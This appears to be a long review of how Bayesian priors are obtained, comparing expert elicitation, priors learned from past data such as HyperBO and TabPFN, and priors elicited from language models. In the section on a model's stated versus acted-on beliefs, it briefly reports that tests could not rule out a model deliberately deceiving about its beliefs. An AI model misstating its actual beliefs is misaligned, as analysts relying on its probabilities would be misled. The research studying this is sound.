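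A direct test would give two groups of experts the same evidence about the same quantities, such as success rates in trials whose results are due soon. One group would write priors by giving a median and quartiles. The other would receive finished priors and revise them as they saw fit. Analysts would record how long each group took, how much its members agreed and how well their priors scored against the trial results. These measures would test the claims about effort, consistency and accuracy separately. Analysts could measure consistency better by asking each expert about some of the same quantities again a few weeks later.

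Researchers would also need to score the unrevised proposals. Otherwise the revised priors might win simply because the proposals were good, as seems to have happened with the maths forecasts. Some proposals should be deliberately too high, too low or too narrow, to show how often experts correct a bad starting point. Another group could write a prior, see the proposal and then revise, which would show whether forming an opinion first reduces anchoring.

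Such a test would have to be large. Suppose that revising improves the log score by 0.1 per quantity on average, and that the difference between the two groups' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 across quantities. The test would need about 200 quantities to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. A panel working at the pace of O'Hagan's 2014 workshop, three quantities a day, would take 67 days to write the priors. Having experts work alone on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as next month's sales of 200 products, would take less time, but the results might not apply to background claims that no data will ever settle.

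## When does a prior learnt from data beat one elicited from people?

An analyst with enough records of past cases, such as monthly sales or drug trials, can estimate a prior from them instead of asking an expert. Whether this prior is better depends on how many similar cases there are, how much they vary, how wrong the expert is, and whether the new case resembles the old ones.

### A break-even condition

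Suppose a new drug belongs to a group of similar drugs whose true success rates vary around a common mean, μ, with variance t². An analyst has one earlier trial result for each of K other drugs in the group. Chance differences between patients add noise with variance s² to each result. The analyst knows both variances but not μ, and estimates μ by averaging the K results.

A single result varies around μ with variance t² + s², because both the drug and the noise contribute. The expected squared error of the average is therefore (t² + s²)/K. If a clinician's guess at μ is off by e, its squared error is e². The learned mean is better on average when

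(t² + s²)/K < e².

With t = s = 1 and e = 0.5, the left side is 2/K and the right side is 0.25, so the analyst needs more than eight past tasks.

These proportions are realistic for small trials. If success rates are near 0.3 and each trial had 20 patients, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the drugs' true success rates also vary by 10 points, the analyst needs nine trials to beat a clinician who is off by five points. With 200 patients in each trial, the analyst would need five. Removing the noise entirely would not reduce that number, because the drugs' true success rates would still vary.

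Results from the new drug make the choice of prior less important, but they don't change which prior is better. When t = s, one new result gets the same weight as the prior mean, which halves the effect of any error in that mean.

The condition assumes that the new case comes from the same population as the old ones. Suppose the earlier trials enrolled patients under 65 and the new one enrols people over 80, for whom the mean success rate differs by d. The average of the old results is now off by d as well as by chance, and the condition becomes

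(t² + s²)/K + d² < e²,

where e is the clinician's error for the new population. More trials of younger patients reduce only the first term. If d is at least e, no number of them is enough. With t and s both at 10 points, the smallest number of past trials that beats the clinician is:

| Clinician's error | No shift | Shift of 2 points | Shift of 4 points | Shift of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
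| 2.5 points | 33 | 89 | Never | Never |
| 5 points | 9 | 10 | 23 | Never |
| 10 points | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Nobody knows e or d beforehand. The analyst can estimate e if the clinician has made similar guesses before, much as Cooke's method tests experts on seed questions. Estimating d is harder, because trials of younger patients don't show how older patients will respond. The analyst has to rely on someone's judgement of how much the two groups differ.

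### Empirical Bayes

A prior needs a width as well as a mean, so the analyst usually has to estimate t too. Empirical Bayes is the practice of estimating the whole prior from past tasks. The analyst chooses the prior under which the past results are most probable, averaging over the unknown true value for each task. If the drugs and the noise both follow bell curves, this means choosing μ and t² to maximise

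Σ log N(yₖ | μ, t² + s²),

where yₖ is the result of the k-th trial and N is the density of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. The best μ is the average of the results. The best t² is their mean squared distance from that average minus s², or zero if the subtraction gives a negative number.

With few tasks, the estimate of t² is often zero even when the tasks differ. If t = s and there are eight past tasks, this happens about 22% of the time. The prior then has no width, and no amount of data on the new drug could move the posterior away from the old average. The analyst can avoid this by putting a prior on t, which requires judging how much drugs in the group could plausibly differ.

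*Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is legitimate to take a prior from data, because data have shaped every informative prior, including an expert's. The analyst only has to avoid using the same data again in the likelihood.

### Priors from historical trials

Mikkola and colleagues report that medical researchers have widely adopted priors based on data. When historical data are available, analysts can use a hierarchical model like the one above or a power prior. A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data, D₀, to a power a between zero and one:

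p(θ) ∝ p(D₀ | θ)^a × p₀(θ),

where p₀ is the prior before the old trial. Suppose an earlier trial found 40 successes in 100 patients and p₀ is flat. With a = 1, every old patient counts fully and the prior is Beta(41, 61). With a = 0.1, the 100 patients count as only ten and the prior is Beta(5, 7). After 12 successes in 20 new patients, the posterior means are 0.43 and 0.53. The choice of a therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on how closely the old trial resembles the new one. A single old trial provides little evidence about that, so an analyst who takes the prior from historical data may still need an expert to help choose a.

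It is unclear whether priors from trials are more or less accurate than experts' priors. Mikkola and colleagues don't rank the two, because their review excludes data-based priors. They say elicitation is preferable in some situations, for example when the available data cannot verify a parameter. A drug with an entirely new mechanism might be such a case, because there would be no past trials of similar drugs to average.

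Historical records can also be selective, since researchers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones. Suppose t and s are again 10 points, and the analyst can find every trial with a result above μ but only half of those below it. The published results will average 3.8 points too high. To beat a clinician who is off by five points, the analyst now needs 18 trials instead of nine. If none of the results below μ are available, the average is 11.3 points too high, and the analyst can't beat that clinician with any number of published trials. A clinician who has read only the published trials may make the same mistake, but one who has heard about the failures can allow for them.

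### Past tuning runs against a hand-set prior

Machine learning offers a more direct comparison. Before training a neural network, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step in gradient descent. Testing one combination can take days, so many engineers use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination. Early in the search, engineers have few results, so the choice depends heavily on the Gaussian process's prior.

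In *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization*, Wang, Dahl and colleagues (2021) recorded about 50,000 evaluations on 24 tuning tasks. Each task combined a dataset, a type of network and a batch size (the number of examples used in each training step), and had four settings to tune. Their method, HyperBO, learns the Gaussian process's mean and kernel from past tasks. One version maximises the marginal likelihood of the past results (empirical Bayes). Another matches the mean and kernel to the averages and correlations of past results at combinations of settings that the team had tried on many tasks.

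One prior compared with the learnt one had been tuned by hand. Specialists adjusted it until an optimiser using it searched 24 mathematical test functions reasonably quickly. This took skill in Bayesian optimisation, but nobody elicited the prior for these particular networks. A specialist who had tuned similar networks before might have supplied a better one.

In the main test, HyperBO learned from at most 18 past tasks, none of which used the same dataset as the new task. After 100 evaluations, the matching version found settings with a lower average error than the hand-tuned prior did on 17 of the 23 test tasks. It did equally well on three and worse on three. Most of the differences were small, such as 20.5% against 20.8% on a set of images in 100 categories. The improvement in speed was larger. On most tasks, both versions needed no more than a third as many evaluations as the best competing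 method to reach the same result.

The hand-tuned prior still beat three other methods that learned from the same record, so past data helped only if the method used them well. With only four results from each past task, every learned method did worse than the hand-tuned prior, but with about 100, the matching version was far ahead. In tests with 3 to 23 past tasks, both versions of HyperBO beat the hand-tuned prior when they had at least 18. That is more than the nine trials in the drug example, but HyperBO has to learn a prior over whole functions instead of a single mean.

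Learned priors can be overconfident too. Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified case with a limited number of possible settings, all tested on every past task. With K past tasks and n results from the new one, the estimated variance averages only (K − n − 1)/K of the correct value. With three new results, that is 60% for ten past tasks and 92% for 50. The problem may be milder if the analyst can assume that the functions vary smoothly and has many results from each past task.

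A few unrepresentative tasks may also distort the prior. In a second collection, which covers older kinds of model, one group of 54 past tasks included two where every combination of settings gave the same result, unlike any of the new tasks in the group. The method that fitted the past tasks best ended more than three times as far from the best available result as the empirical Bayes version of HyperBO. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two tasks caused the gap, but the methods also differed in other ways.

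Even a learned prior includes choices people made. *HyperBO+* (2022), a follow-up that learns a distribution over Gaussian processes, assumes that the mean is constant and that the correlation between two points depends only on the distance between them. If those assumptions are wrong, training on more past tasks will not correct them.

### Meta-learning and pre-trained weights

Meta-learning applies a similar idea to neural networks. McCoy and Griffiths used it to find starting weights from which a network could learn many formal languages quickly. *Cognitive analyses of machine learning systems* (Grant, 2022) interprets a common form of meta-learning as a way to estimate the parameters of a hierarchical model. The starting weights correspond to μ, and brief training keeps the weights for each task close to them. Well and colleagues noted that the proof covers only much simpler models.

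If there are several kinds of task, a single starting point may suit some of them poorly. Grant therefore also fits a mixture of starting points, which can grow when a new kind of task appears. She tested it on a sequence that moved between polynomials, sine waves and sawtooth waves. Methods without this flexibility lost much of their ability on one kind of task while training on another, but the growing mixture did not.

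Developers often have just one large past task, such as classifying the photographs in a collection called ImageNet. They usually reuse the trained weights as a starting point for a new task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues turned them into a prior. They continued the original training for a while and recorded how the weights moved, which showed the directions in which the weights could change without doing much harm. They summarised this as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and used

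N(μ, λΣ)

as the prior for the new task, where λ is at least one.

The factor λ is needed because one past task cannot show how much tasks differ. More photographs narrow the posterior for the original task, but the best weights for a new task may be just as far away as before. The team chose λ by trying several values on held-out data from the new task. Setting λ too small reduced accuracy much more than setting it too large.

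Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared their learned prior with the usual Gaussian centred on zero and with the standard practice of reusing only the weights. Their prior gave better results than both on four image-classification datasets, and it helped most when the new task had a moderate amount of data. They also tested it on marking out the objects in an image, scored by how well the marked regions overlap the true ones. The best learned prior scored 0.5 to 1 point higher than the zero-centred prior, for example 76.5 against 75.5 on street scenes. These comparisons show that the learned prior is better than a default one, but none involved an expert, and it is hard to see how an expert could have stated beliefs about millions of weights.

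### TabPFN, a network trained on invented tables

TabPFN's prior is harder to classify as learned or human. Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues developed TabPFN to predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. They published the second version in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a network on artificial tables rather than real ones. *TabClustPFN* (2026), which adapts the method to grouping similar rows, puts the number of tables at about 130 million.

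A program written by people first generates a mechanism, φ, typically a random set of cause-and-effect relationships. It uses that mechanism to generate a table, then hides some of the labels. The network receives the labelled rows, D, and the other columns of an unlabelled row, x\*, and outputs a probability distribution for the missing label, y\*. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its average log score over many such tables.

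As with human forecasters, the log score rewards correct probabilities, so the network would achieve the best average score by giving the Bayesian prediction,

p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

This is the usual posterior-weighted average, taken over mechanisms. The prior over mechanisms, p(φ), is the table-generating program. Once trained, the network can make predictions for a real table in a single pass, without changing its weights. Bourgin and colleagues had used a similar approach when they trained a network on predictions from BEAST, but BEAST is a theory of one subject, whereas TabPFN's designers had to describe tables in general.

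The designers' assumptions still matter after training. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates are closely tied to its prior. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces successors to TabPFN, explains that such a network works better the more a real table resembles those drawn from the prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch can make lending predictions less accurate and less well calibrated.

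Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, measured how much the design of the prior matters. They trained the same small network on 40,000 artificial tables from each of several generators, with the same amount of computation, then tested it on real tables. The score below is the probability that the network ranks a random case from a class above a random case from outside it, so 0.5 is chance:

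| Generator of the artificial tables | TabArena (21 real tables) | OpenML-CC18 (31 real tables) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, first version | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL, first version | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL, second version | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Several kinds of mechanism combined in each table | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| As above, plus tables with one kind of mechanism | 0.832 | 0.831 |

The first three generators come from TabPFN and a competing system, and the last two are the team's own. The older generators' low scores do not mean that the released TabPFN is close to guessing, since its developers trained a larger network on far more tables. The team was testing its own design and works for a company that builds such systems, but the comparison isolates the prior better than most. Evidently, two human-designed priors can differ in performance as much as a good method and a poor one.

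*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) notes that some of TabPFN's successors also use real tables. Their priors are therefore partly learned. Designers can also use real data indirectly, by changing a generator after seeing how their network performs on real tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the system's developer, Prior Labs, describes such changes. The designers adjusted the generator to produce more realistic tables with very many columns, with columns that have many categories, and with rows that fall into groups.

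On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, the strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first of 89 methods. It beat the best method outside this family of pre-trained networks in 96% of comparisons. Besides changing the prior, the designers doubled the width of the network and changed how it reads numbers, so the new prior accounts for only part of the result. The competing methods were other algorithms, many of them tuned at length, so the result doesn't show how TabPFN would compare with a statistician using a prior elicited from someone who knew the subject of each table.

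### Patterns that all the past data share

Learning a prior from many tasks does not protect against a misleading pattern that occurs in all of them. Suppose the huskies in each of 500 collections of dog photographs are on snow. A prior fitted to those collections will treat snow as a sign of a husky, and adding more collections like them will strengthen the association. In the break-even condition, this increases K but leaves d unchanged. Someone who knows that huskies also live in places without snow can correct the prior without looking at the photographs.

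People who design artificial tables can build in such traps deliberately. Bouadi and colleagues generate some columns whose relationship to the label changes between the labelled rows and the rows to be predicted. In the labelled rows, the value in such a column is

λy + noise,

where y is the label on a standard scale. In the other rows it is ±ρλy + noise, where ρ is at most one. The relationship therefore becomes weaker, reverses, or both. A network that relies too heavily on these columns gets a poor score in training. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes another example, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, whose prior lets the causal mechanism change over time.

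Whether adding misleading columns and other shifts helped depended on the rest of the prior. When Bouadi and colleagues added them to their simplest generator, the TabArena score rose from 0.788 to 0.801, but when they added them to the generator in the last row of the table, it fell from 0.832 to 0.819. They argue that these benchmarks contain little distribution shift, so they cannot show the main benefit of training on it.

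Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena, a benchmark that does include such shifts. Some of its tables require predictions for a hospital or country that is absent from the labelled rows, and others require predictions for a later period. Conventional neural networks, tuned separately for each table, still did best on both kinds. When the developers left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competing model. However, on some of the grouped tables, they gave their own models the group each row belonged to, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

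The designers did not foresee all of these difficulties. They adjusted the prior for grouped tables after a study co-written by several TabPFN developers showed that earlier networks of this type were outperformed on such tables.

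## Can a language model replace the expert as the source of a prior?

TabPFN's prior combines human design with training on artificial tables. A language model's prior also mixes human judgement with data, because it is learned from existing text, much of which consists of judgements that people wrote down, such as a clinician's review of a treatment. When an analyst asks a model how strongly age affects the risk of heart disease, the answer may draw on trial results, expert opinion or common misconceptions, and the analyst can't easily tell which.

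### Ways of asking for the prior

The most direct method is to ask the language model for numbers. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) describe a prediction task to a language model and ask for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient in a linear model. They repeat the request with 100 rewordings of the description and combine the resulting normal distributions into one prior.

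In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model to each propose a moderately informative set of priors and a weaker one, justify every number, and state their confidence in each set. On a public heart disease dataset, all three models gave 60% to 65% confidence to their moderately informative sets, and every coefficient in those sets had the same sign as in the data.

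Riegler and colleagues then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each set was from the estimates that the data alone would give. The score is high when a prior gives little probability to values the data support. Claude's preferred set scored worse than its weaker set (2.15 against 1.07), as did Gemini's (4.04 against 1.55). ChatGPT's preferred set scored better than its weaker one, which was extremely wide. So the detailed justifications did not reliably lead to the better choice.

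A third method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, asked GPT-4o for the correlation between two variables and calculated the probability of every number it might have written, such as 0.60 or 0.69. They replaced each number with a bell curve and added the curves together, weighted by those probabilities. They chose a standard deviation of 0.4 for the curves to suit 300 known correlations, which they left out of the final test.

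The test covered 2,096 pairs of variables from real datasets. The log scores below are averages in natural logarithms, and higher is better:

| Prior | True correlation inside the 95% interval | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat between −1 and 1 | 92.3% | −0.69 |
| Mean and standard deviation stated by GPT-4o | 49.1% | −4.10 |
| Token probabilities, width by a standard rule | 59.9% | −1.73 |
| Token probabilities, width fitted to known correlations | 89.2% | −0.27 |

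Priors built from GPT-4o's stated means and standard deviations did much worse than a flat prior. GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of the pairs, apparently because it treated the question as one about random variation in a sample of 100. The best prior had the right sign for 78.8% of the pairs, but its good calibration came from the 300 known correlations, so much of its usefulness came from real data.

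The fourth method infers the prior from a series of the model's estimates instead of asking for it directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a technique that psychologists use with people, similar to the chains of choices described earlier. To elicit a prior for a success rate, a program might show the model 6 successes in 20 trials and ask it to estimate the rate. The program then simulates 20 new trials at the estimated rate, shows the model the result in a new prompt, and repeats the cycle. If every estimate is a random draw from the model's posterior, the estimates eventually follow its prior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains with GPT-4, on questions about proportions, causes and everyday quantities.

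The result depends on each estimate being a random draw from the model's posterior. Suppose a model's prior is Beta(4, 9), but it always reports the mean of its posterior. With 20 trials per step, the chain has the right average, 0.31, but its spread implies a weight of 34 patients instead of 13. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the task about proportions and proposes a way to tell whether a model's answers are random or deterministic.

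### Does the prior improve predictions?

Capstick and colleagues tested priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 on five clinical datasets. For each dataset and amount of training data, at least one of the three gave the best results. The most striking result came from their own study of people with dementia, in which home sensors recorded activity and urine tests showed whether they had an infection. With a prior from a language model, a predictive model needed about 15 test results to match the best accuracy it could reach without that prior. Collecting the extra results needed without the prior would have taken another 220 days.

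Their comparison was with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one, not with a prior from human experts. That default is easy to beat. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) compared priors from language models with several stronger defaults, including empirical Bayes priors centred on zero with a width estimated from the data. On a public diabetes dataset with 20 training cases, a prior from Claude Opus 4.7 gave a prediction error 13% lower than the bell curve did, but only 0.8% lower than the best default did.

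They also tested 18 datasets chosen by a rule they had fixed in advance, using priors from a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With 20 training cases, the model's prior beat the best default on six datasets, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight it made little difference, and on four it was worse by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four contained artificial data with misleading descriptions that might also fool a human expert. The other two contained real measurements, so misleading descriptions don't explain all the failures.

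These results suggest that a prior from a language model can help when data are very scarce, but a good default prior often does about as well. Zou and Liu ran most of their tests on the smaller model, so a stronger model might do better.

### The glioblastoma study

In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) got priors from chatbots instead of from the specialist a statistician would normally interview. They studied glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer with a median survival of 12 to 15 months. The disease is uncommon, so trials are small. Their data covered 28 adults, of whom eight had conventional radiotherapy and 20 had a schedule with fewer, larger doses.

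Evans and colleagues wanted to estimate the hazard ratio, which is the death rate at any given time under the new schedule divided by the rate under the conventional one. A ratio above one means patients on the new schedule die sooner. They told ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to act as a radiation oncologist, review the trials of both treatments, and propose an informative and a non-informative prior. They assumed a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio.

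A radiation oncologist reviewed the priors only after the chatbots had proposed them, and judged them sensible. This reverses the usual order of elicitation, and Evans and colleagues say it saved weeks of work. But the oncologist gave no prior beforehand, so the study can't show how far the chatbots' priors differed from what an expert would have said. The evidence on anchoring also suggests that approving a finished proposal is a weak check.

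Evans and colleagues report that the data and every prior together gave a probability of about 97.5% that the new schedule was worse. They took this as a sign that the priors were conservative. However, the published posteriors don't fit the published priors. Each cell below gives a median hazard ratio, with a 95% interval in brackets where there is one:

| Chatbot | Prior | Reported posterior | Posterior implied by the prior and data |
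|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 (0.85–2.77) | 2.74 (1.02–9.61) | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 (0.77–1.57) | 2.68 (1.00–9.41) | 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 (0.89–1.28) | 2.71 (1.00–9.37) | 1.1 |

The last column follows from the analysis with Grok's non-informative prior, which is so wide that its posterior reflects almost nothing but the data. On the log scale, that posterior is roughly a bell curve with a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.60. If a chatbot's informative prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the combined mean is

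(μ/σ² + 1.02/0.60²) / (1/σ² + 1/0.60²).

In this model, adding data to such a prior should also narrow it, yet all three reported posteriors are far wider than their priors. These posteriors look almost the same as the one from the non-informative prior, so the software may not have applied the informative priors as listed. The probability that the new schedule is worse would still be about 98% under ChatGPT's listed prior, but only about 84% under Gemini's or Grok's.

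These priors were not conservative either. The variance of a log hazard ratio is roughly four divided by the number of deaths when the two groups are of similar size. By that measure, ChatGPT's prior carries as much weight as a trial with 44 deaths, Gemini's as one with 123, and Grok's as one with about 460. If an analyst had applied Grok's prior correctly, data from 28 patients would have changed it almost not at all.

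### Knowledge or memory of the test data?

Many tests of priors from language models use public datasets that have appeared in tutorials for years, so the model may have memorised results from them. A prior should reflect general knowledge, such as that risk rises with age. If it instead reflects memorised results from the dataset under analysis, the analysis counts the same data twice, and the test overstates how useful the prior would be on new data.

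Capstick and colleagues addressed this with their private infection data, on which all three models' priors improved accuracy at every amount of training data. Zou and Liu used 1,434 house sales in New York City from May and June 2026, too recent for the models to have seen. With 20 training cases, the prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error 5.8% lower than the best default's. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 cases and disappeared by 100.

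When Zou and Liu replaced the variable names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same uninformative prior every time. The useful information therefore came from associations with the names. In another test, they described to Gemini three situations governed by formulas from physics and economics, without giving the formulas. Gemini's priors had the right sign for every relevant variable and a mean of zero for every irrelevant one, but the effect sizes were wrong. The correct signs and zero means are hard to explain by memorisation of a dataset, because these datasets did not exist before the test.

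*Distribird* (2026) uses AI agents to derive a prior from the scientific literature instead of relying on what a model learned in training. The agents search for sources, weight each by relevance, fit a distribution to the published values and record where each value came from. An analyst can then check whether the sources include the data under analysis.

### Are the distributions too narrow?

Human experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and language models often do the same. Zou and Liu cite a 2026 test by Hobor and colleagues, in which eleven models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. In Zou and Liu's own tests, the figure ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the dataset, so an analyst can't correct the problem by widening every interval by the same factor. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) argues that elicitation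 is much more reliable for the signs and relative order of effects than for their sizes or the widths of intervals.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, with 294 people. Participants considered a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

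The models' answers varied far less than people's. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. When Claude was asked for this share first, all 210 of its final answers gave a 100% probability that the person who had performed surgery was the doctor.

The spread of repeated answers doesn't measure the width of a prior, since a model could give the same wide distribution every time. Similarly, differences between 294 people don't show how uncertain each one was. A prior probability of exactly zero is a problem in any case, because Bayes' rule can never raise it, even if further evidence showed that the hospital did let some nurses operate.

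### Does a model act on the beliefs it states?

A language model might state one probability but make decisions that imply another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

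If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient, adding the model's decision should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis based on that probability. Yamin and colleagues found that adding the decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and task. It reduced the error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama. The stated probabilities therefore left out some of what the models had inferred, but only a little for the strongest models.

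Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, while the results for the other six were less certain. Passing both tests does not prove that a model's stated belief is its real one, and they acknowledge that the tests could not rule out deliberate deception by a sufficiently sophisticated system.

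Capstick and colleagues found a larger mismatch in an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They asked it to predict outcomes directly, as a linear model would, and worked out the coefficients its predictions implied. These were often close to zero, unlike those in the priors it had stated for the same tasks. The researchers suspect that the model had the relevant knowledge but could not use it when making predictions. If so, the stated prior was better than the implied one. An analyst who only wants accurate predictions can test the stated prior on data without knowing whether the model uses it. The mismatch matters more to someone who treats the stated prior as an explanation of the model's decisions.

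### Agreement between models

Close agreement among language models is weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues write that three human experts would be unlikely to agree as closely as their three chatbots did. The chatbots agreed less closely than this suggests, since ChatGPT's median of 1.54 lies well outside Grok's 95% interval.

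Zou and Liu measured how similar the mistakes were. The errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from the same model, from rewordings of the prompt or from models made by different companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. If single answers have a typical error of σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of K answers is

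σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

If K = 20 answers from a language model have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.95, their average is only about 2% more accurate than a single answer. An analyst who treated the answers as independent would give the prior 20 times the weight of one answer.

Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report a variable's overall relationship with the outcome, whereas a regression coefficient measures its effect while the other variables stay fixed. For instance, larger houses have more rooms, so the number of rooms may be strongly related to price but add little once the floor area is known. The same mistake may explain why all three models in Riegler and colleagues' study overestimated the effect of age on heart disease, since that regression included maximum heart rate, which falls with age. When Zou and Liu removed this component of the error, the correlations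 between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Rewording the prompt did not fix the problem.

### Comparisons with human experts

Few studies compare language models directly with human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) has a model play a panel of five experts with different backgrounds, who give estimates and revise them in a second round. It compares these estimates with those of two human panels from an earlier study of risk. They differed most on a technical task called "Unbreakable", for which the models gave 51% to 61% and the human panels gave 30% to 39%. The human experts had noted that the task was easier than the time people took to solve it suggested, which may explain the gap.

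A language model that agrees with human experts may still be inaccurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that groups of human experts differ so much on questions about AI risk that the human baseline is itself uncertain. Some workshop participants were uneasy about simulated experts because so little evidence supports them, but there was also strong interest in testing whether they could replace human experts.

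*HapBO* (2026) compares how much the two sources speed up Bayesian optimisation, the method engineers use to tune networks, on a specialised benchmark called the Neuro-MOSAICS Cortical panel. A prior from a language model alone was no better than the ordinary method, because the model lacked knowledge of the field. With one informative sentence from a human expert added to the prompt, the search reached the ordinary method's final result in fewer than half the trials. A prior based on earlier experiments did about as well. This is a single niche example, but it suggests that an expert's time may be most valuable where little has been published.

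### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Experts often can't explain how they make their decisions, which limits what interviews can elicit. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could infer how experts decide from their behaviour. They took 320 conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake in mathematics, with replies from a novice tutor and an expert teacher, and asked GPT-4o to write down how the experts chose what to say. For comparison, they used guidance that other researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

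About 450 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then replied to pupils' mistakes, most of them after reading one version of the guidance. Those who read no guidance scored an average of 0.84 points below expert teachers on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap was 0.43 points for those who read the guidance from interviews and 0.48 for those who read guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations. Those who read the guidance based on the conversations scored about the same as the experts.

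GPT-4o also did the scoring, which may have favoured its own guidance. That guidance scored higher than the interview-based guidance mainly because it led to more caring replies, and the two versions did not differ significantly in how useful the replies were. GPT-4o may therefore have picked up the experts' manner more than their understanding of mathematics.

Cho and colleagues studied advice, but an analyst could try something similar with priors. For example, a language model could read a clinician's past treatment decisions and infer the success rates the clinician expected. The analyst could then compare those rates with the clinician's stated prior and score both against later patients' outcomes.

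## How should a human prior and a learned prior be combined, and who decides between them?

An analyst may have two priors for the same quantity, such as one from a clinician and one estimated from past trials. New results can help settle which deserves more trust and may show that one was badly wrong.

### Detecting prior-data conflict

Suppose a clinician's prior for the effect of a treatment is N(0, 1), a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A measurement of 3 with a noise variance of 1 gives the posterior N(1.5, 0.5). A measurement of 10 with the same noise would give N(5, 0.5), which is just as narrow even though its mean is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the measurement.

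*Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) defines prior-data conflict as the prior putting all its probability in the tails of the likelihood. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) notes that standard priors such as the normal distribution are insensitive to conflict. The posterior does not reveal a conflict, so the analyst needs to check for one separately.

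Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed a widely used check for conflict between a prior and the data in 2006. As *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) explains, it locates the observed result within the distribution of results that the prior predicted. Here the prior and the noise together predict N(0, 2), under which a result at least as far from zero as 3 has a probability of 0.034. In the earlier treatment example, Beta(4, 9) gives a total probability of 0.07 to results no more probable than 12 successes in 20. The prior therefore narrowly passes at a threshold of 0.05, but it would have failed with 13 successes.

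The check uses only the number of successes, because their order carries no information about the success rate. If the first 12 patients had all recovered and none of the last eight had, the analyst should doubt the likelihood's assumption of a constant rate rather than the prior.

A more common check compares the data with predictions from the posterior. But the posterior has already moved towards the data, so the measurement of 3 gets a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.034. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes such checks as conservative and discusses alternatives that avoid using the data twice.

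A prior can pass the check for conflict with the data and still be poor. A flat prior, for example, gives all 21 possible results of a 20-patient trial the same probability, so no result can conflict with it. An analyst therefore can't choose between two priors by comparing how easily they pass.

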